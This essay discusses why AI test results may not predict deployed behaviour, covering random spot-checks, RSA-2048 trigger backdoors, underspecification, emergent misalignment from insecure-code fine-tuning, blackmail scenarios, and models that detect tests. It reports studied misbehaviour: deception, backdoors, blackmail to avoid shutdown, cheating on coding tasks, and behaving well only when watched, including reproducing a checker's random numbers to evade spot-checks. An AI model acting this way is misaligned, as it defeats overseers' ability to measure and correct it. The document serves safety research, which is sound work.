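Christiano wanted AI systems to generalise to new questions as people would. In his proposal, one system learns background assumptions that help people make good forecasts. A second system then learns to predict what people would forecast if they had those assumptions. People could in principle use the assumptions to answer any new question, so engineers could train the second system on the kinds of questions it would be asked in use. Christiano argued that its data would therefore be i.i.d.

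Evan Hubinger doubted that data are ever strictly i.i.d. in the relevant sense, because some cases are for training and others are for use, and a deceptive system might respond to that difference. He thought the proposal was valuable instead because people can check any answer the system gives. If they decide at random when to check, they get a representative sample of its behaviour in use. Hubinger called this property "verifiability", but Genin and Kelly's notion of verifiability applies to statistical hypotheses rather than individual answers.

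A critic replied that this was ordinary held-out testing with a new name. Randomly dividing live cases into checked and unchecked ones makes the two groups comparable, so the standard guarantee for i.i.d. data applies. But both sides agreed that, for safety, matching test data to deployment data matters more than matching training data to test data. A company could train its assistant only on short questions and still get an unbiased estimate of its failure rate on legal contracts by grading a random sample of the contracts users sent.

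The critic was right about the mathematics, and Hubinger's point explains why it applies. In Meng's terms, the random number generator keeps $\rho$ close to zero whatever users do. Suppose the company checks each live request with probability 1%. If $k$ of the 10 million answers are failures, the chance that the checks miss all of them is $0.99^k$, which is about 5% for $k = 300$. So if the checks find no failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that there were at most about 300. This holds even if users changed their habits every week, because the calculation does not involve a distribution of requests.

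This conclusion covers only the period in which the checks took place. It comes too late to inform the decision to release the assistant, and if the company stops checking, its confidence about later requests again depends on the persistence claim. Hubinger saw a further benefit in continuing to check, because a deceptive system has much more freedom if it expects people to trust its answers than if it knows they may check any of them.

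### What random checks can miss

Random checks measure a system's average behavior, as Hubinger acknowledged, and do not rule out a rare disaster. If the company checks 1% of answers, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 failures, but only a 1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once. Random checks are enough if each failure does little harm, but if one answer can do irreparable harm, the company also has to search for the worst cases directly. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

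The results also depend on how well the checkers detect failures. If they miss half of all failures at random, the limit rises from 300 to about 600. If they miss every failure of one kind, such as a subtle error in a legal argument, the checks put no limit on the number of failures of that kind.

Hubinger's proposal makes this problem harder in one respect. He suggested that checkers could look at the system's answer and its justification instead of working out the answer themselves, which would let them check questions they could not easily answer alone. The critic objected that this approach assumes that claims that convince people are true. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that other safety methods already make this assumption, including debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

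The random choices must also be unpredictable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, and a system that could reproduce the calculation could behave well only on the answers that people were going to check. Its errors would then depend on which answers were selected, even though the selection still did not depend on the errors, and $\rho$ would be negative again. Hubinger did not expect truly random numbers to be hard to get.

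A harder case is a system that responds to a sign of the date that engineers cannot imitate. They can write "2030" in a test request, but Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who had the primes could confirm them by multiplying, but nobody has published them, and finding them is far beyond ordinary computing. If a system behaves well unless its input contains these primes, its makers cannot write the input that would reveal the bad behavior, though people may be able to in future.

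A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* calls the example contrived but useful for showing a limit of adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the original system misbehave, and engineers then train the original system to behave well on them. If the search found every bad input, the trained system would behave acceptably in all cases. But the search cannot find an input that contains the primes, so the training never penalises the bad behaviour.

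The critic in the 2020 exchange applied the example to a system that predicts Covid case numbers. The system uses a sensible formula until someone factors RSA-2048, and then predicts a billion cases so that everyone stays indoors. Before then, every check confirms that its answers are good. Afterwards, checking 1% of answers would probably catch the system within 300 bad predictions, but that is too late if the first one does the damage. The system resembles the spam filter that reverses its labels in 2030, except that the engineers could have exposed the filter by changing the clock on a test computer.

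### The learner's implicit prior

Hubinger also worried that training on even perfectly i.i.d. data could produce a harmful system if the learner's inductive bias favours harmful hypotheses. He described this bias as an implicit prior, meaning that the training method in effect gives some hypotheses more weight than others from the start.

The critic regarded this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem with no consequence for safety, because a system with a bad prior would do badly on held-out data and its makers would not release it. That is a good answer for a prior that produces poor predictions on ordinary cases, but not for one that favours systems which do well on ordinary cases and badly on some that the test leaves out. For example, a preference for the label-reversing spam filter would not affect any score before 2030.

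Engineers have only limited influence over this preference. *Returning to ARC* calls the available tools for controlling how models generalise "very crude". It adds that no way of training on behaviour can specifically penalise models that seek reward for its own sake, or models that scheme by hiding their real aims until it is safe to act on them.

### Infinitely many ways to go wrong

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws the much stronger conclusion that safety researchers are trying to do something impossible when they try to align AI with human values.

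Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the data from before that date fit both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. Arvan adds that no language model has had power over humanity, so no test has covered that condition, and researchers can only extrapolate from simulations. He thinks studying a model's internal workings does not help, because those observations are finite too. For any record of good behaviour, infinitely many misaligned rules would have produced the same record. He concludes that tests give an illusion of safety, and that people can control AI only in the way they control each other, through incentives, deterrence and policing.

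Arvan is right that the record fits infinitely many misaligned rules. This is Goodman's riddle, with honesty in place of green. But it does not follow from the number of rules that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, as he concludes. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.05% to the model turning dishonest tomorrow, and gives each later day half the probability of the day before. Infinitely many misaligned rules then have a total probability of 0.1%. Arvan's conclusion requires weighting every rule equally, as in the sceptical reading of the no-free-lunch theorems, and on that assumption nobody could learn anything from experience.

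Counting the rules that fit a model's past behaviour would also make bad behaviour uninformative. For every rule "be honest until some date, then lie", there is a rule "lie until that date, then be honest". A model that failed every test would then be no more suspect than one that passed. Arvan does not accept this, since he opens his article with chatbots that threatened their users and treats their threats as evidence of a problem.

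One objection is that the argument would equally undermine trust in gravity. Everything that has ever fallen is consistent with gravity ending in 2027, 2028 or any later year, and gravity continues under only one hypothesis. Arvan's side answers that people can safely prefer the simplest explanation of nature but not of a language model, because training can have complicated, unintended effects that appear only when conditions change.

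This answer gives up the argument from counting, because gravity has just as many rivals, and relies instead on the claim that there is a particular reason to expect a language model to change. That claim is plausible for some models. Unlike gravity, a system that could recognise a test, and that had aims its makers would not allow, would gain by behaving well until the test was over. Arvan makes this point too, and researchers have measured how often models treat a situation as a possible test. But training often generalises in the way its designers hoped. For example, assistants that learned to follow instructions from mostly English examples also follow them in other languages.

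A language model also differs from an emerald in that its makers have a complete copy of it, and the numbers in that copy determine how likely it is to give any answer to any input. But they have no practical way to work out what those numbers imply for inputs they have not tried. Makers of computer chips have solved a similar problem. Nobody could test a processor on every pair of numbers it might have to divide, and in 1994 a fault in division cost Intel 475 million dollars. The company then turned to mathematical proofs about the design, which cover untested cases. Honesty is much harder to define than division, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. This is a limit of present methods, and the fact that many rules fit the same test record does not show that the limit is permanent.

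Arvan's remedy also depends on induction. If a model has always responded to incentives, its behavior so far fits the rule "respond to incentives until January 1, 2030" as well as it fits the same rule without a date. If finite evidence could never justify trusting a tested model, it could not justify trusting a policed one either.

On more moderate views, evidence can still matter. *Returning to ARC* gives a guess of 20–30% for the chance that existing methods for alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. New experiments could raise or lower that estimate, even though infinitely many misaligned rules will fit the record whatever the experiments find.

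## Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Infinitely many rules fit any test record, but this does not show that training ever produces models that follow different rules. Researchers have tested whether it does by training models that score almost the same on one test and then giving them cases of another kind. The models often differ on the new cases, sometimes widely.

### One hundred copies of a language model

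The clearest early example comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model that is tiny by current standards, 100 times on the same data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples.

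On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then gave them sentence pairs that expose a common shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that scores 0% is applying the wrong rule every time, since guessing would give some right answers.

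The standard test could not reveal this because two models' scores can differ by at most the share of test cases on which they give different answers. Suppose only 1 in 200 sentence pairs in the test depends on word order in this way. A model that gets 66% of those pairs right would then score a third of a percentage point higher overall than a model that gets none of them right.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many points that fit the data equally well, and that a network's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models that used sentence structure and the models that relied on shared words lay in separate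 "basins", regions of parameter settings with low error that are divided by settings with higher error. The parameters therefore contained information about which rule a model had learned that its test score did not, but researchers still needed the second test to learn which basin was the good one.

Models trained with different seeds can get different test scores even when they are equally good, because they make mistakes on different questions and some will do better on any finite test by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on recognising paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came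 from real differences in how good the models were.

A company that trained many copies of the smaller model and kept the best scorers would therefore gain almost nothing. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set, a separate set of held-out examples, scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. But this kind of luck cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%.

### When the data leave the rule open

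In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Engineers tend to treat such predictors as interchangeable, although they may behave very differently in use.

One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and $\gamma$ the rate at which infected people recover. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people after $t$ days is approximately

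$$I(t) \approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - \gamma$. Suppose one forecaster estimates $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day, and another estimates $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.4$. Both predict that cases will grow by 22% a day, and both will pass a test on early days that neither used for fitting. But the share of the population eventually infected depends on the ratio $\beta/\gamma$, so the first forecaster expects about 94% and the second about 58%.

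D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language, genomics, and predicting patients' risks from health records. They trained each system several times with small changes such as a new random seed, checked that the versions did equally well on held-out data, and then ran "stress tests" on cases that mattered in practice. For a system that reads images of the retina, one test used images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

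They contrast this with the more familiar problem in which the old data lack information that a predictor needs for the new cases. In the problem they describe, the same procedure can produce both good and bad predictors, and the held-out test cannot distinguish between them. Höltgen and Williamson's income models, which were equally accurate but disagreed about many individuals, are a milder case.

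Researchers have produced such differences deliberately in more recent language models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that first train on synthetic documents, with each model's documents discussing a different statement of the principles behind the behaviour their makers want. Both models then go through identical alignment fine-tuning, which is training on examples of that behaviour. They can still end up with different values, so the examples alone do not determine what a model learns from them. Its earlier training affects how it extends the examples to new cases.

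### A second test from the same source

If the sampling claim holds for a test, a second test from the same source should give nearly the same score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, then the main computer vision benchmark). They followed the original procedures for collecting and cleaning the images as closely as they could.

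Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so chance would account for only about one point of the drop. Despite a careful attempt to sample from the same distribution, the new images came from a different one.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test, and each point of improvement on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. Many researchers had expected a drop for another reason. They had used the same test images for years to choose between models, so later models might have become fitted to those images. If that had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most.

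In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias. Recht's team had selected new images by how readily people agreed with their labels, so that they would be as easy as the old ones. But only a few people judged each image, so some looked easier than they were. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The correction makes the models look better, but the bias also shows how hard it is to repeat a sampling procedure exactly, even for experts with the original instructions.

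### Narrow training with broad effects

The examples so far are of small models that do one task. Current assistants do thousands, and fine-tuning an assistant on one task can change how it behaves on others.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

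In another version, the code was insecure only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model trained on this code almost never gave harmful answers unless the phrase appeared. An engineer who tested it without the phrase would have found it about as safe as the original. This model is a real counterpart to the spam filter that reverses its labels, except that a phrase triggers the change instead of a date.

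Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples before training works surprisingly poorly as a precaution against unwanted traits. Their team at Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had been through fine-tuning only. They looked at traits including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, where an AI system reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

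Much of the cause was the "teacher", the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the examples pass on the traits. So engineers can read their training data, find nothing wrong, and still not know what a model will learn from it.

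### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic found the blackmail problem in its own Claude 4 models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats. In the blackmail scenario, the model instead acts on its own and can send emails. They think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on how its original text data, including science fiction, suggest an AI would behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

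The team first tried the direct remedy of training on thousands of scenarios like those in the test, with an AI that behaves well in each. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
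| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data look least like the test, since the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks, without tools. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most, because the rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

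Training on scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, as did that of the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models looked equally safe when compared only on blackmail, but in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

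Training on reasons and principles generalized further. The advice data also gave the best results on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

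This is good evidence that some training generalises better than other training. It is weaker evidence about how low the true rates are, because the team compared many data sets on the same scenarios, and the best of many results is partly luck. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even the audits cover a finite list of failures and their methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

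OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar experiment, which used documents that portray AI as either aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents changed the model's behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not contradict each other, but engineers cannot assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

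Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after the work on blackmail, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Models that can recognise a test

Before a release, engineers support the persistence claim by arguing that the differences between test and use, such as later dates and different people sending the requests, should not affect how well the assistant answers. But making a test more realistic does not change the fact that it is a test. If a model can detect this and behaves differently as a result, the claim fails even when users send exactly the requests that the engineers tried.

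The size of the error depends on two things. Let $t$ be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and $u$ the share of cases in real use that it treats as tests. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ be its failure rates when it takes a case for a test and when it takes it for real. If nothing else differs, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} - \text{failure rate in test} = (t - u)(p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{test}}).$$

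Suppose the company's assistant treats 96% of test requests and 10% of real ones as tests, never fails on those requests, and fails on 2% of the rest. The engineers would see about 8 failures in 10,000 test requests and forecast 8,000 in 10 million real ones, but there would be about 180,000. The forecast would be right if $u$, the share of real requests the assistant treats as tests, were also 96%.

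Current models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of test awareness by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). The 96% and 60% figures come from different tests, so they do not show which model is more suspicious.

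These figures estimate $t$, not $u$, which engineers can learn only from real use. The figures may also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into ordinary sentences and found cases where the model appeared to take its situation for a test but did not mention this in its output.

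Several experiments have tested whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns of internal activity connected with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is consistent with suspicion having improved its behaviour, although suppressing part of a network's activity might also impair it in other ways.

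*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, a quick study that its author calls tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a programming task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flaws in its grading, so its low rates on obvious traps were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

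Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with their responses to comparable ones in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

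Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This is compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, because the line added there also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model's behaviour seems to depend less on whether it recognises a test than on what it infers the test rewards. Engineers therefore cannot correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that its real behaviour is always somewhat worse than its test behaviour.

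Making tests more realistic can help, which is one reason Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations. But to confirm that a test is realistic enough, engineers have to compare how the model behaves in the test with how it behaves in use. Random checks of live requests avoid this problem because the model is answering real requests, which are checked only afterwards.

### Regularities across models

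The evidence for reliable generalisation is also strong. In Recht's experiment, the scores fell but the models stayed in nearly the same order. A line through the other models' results could have predicted a model's accuracy on the new test quite well from its accuracy on the old one. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similarly close relations between old and new accuracy for many pairs of data sets, across models of very different designs. Exceptions included images of tissue from different hospitals, where models with similar accuracy on the old data varied widely on the new.

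Safety training can also carry over to new settings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, while trying to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

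OpenAI reports something similar from practice. After incidents with a model that could work for long periods, the company paused internal use of the model and built new tests from those incidents. Improving performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

These successes seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that training on similar scenarios did not help elsewhere. Variety may explain the difference. A model can do well on one type of scenario by learning something narrow, but this is harder when it has to improve on several different benchmarks at once. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped. When they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, Claude improved faster on the blackmail scenarios and others like them, although no exercise required using the tools.

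Regularities like these can support a forecast for a particular model. If every earlier image classifier lost between 11 and 14 points on the new ImageNet test, we can reasonably expect a similar loss from the next classifier of the same general kind. But this induction is over whole models instead of requests, and the sample is much smaller. Suppose the company has released 20 assistants, and each failed in use at no more than twice its rate in the test. By the same calculation as the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident only that the chance of the next release breaking the pattern is below 14%. Even this bound requires the company to judge the next release exchangeable with the earlier ones, and releases that share code and training data provide less information than 20 independent cases would.

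The judgement is easiest to defend when the new model resembles the old ones and nobody has trained it on the test, and hardest when the model has an ability its predecessors lacked. As far as peralice knows, Fable 5.2 is the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test. An earlier article by peralice had described how models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious, a pattern that Fable 5.2 broke four days later.
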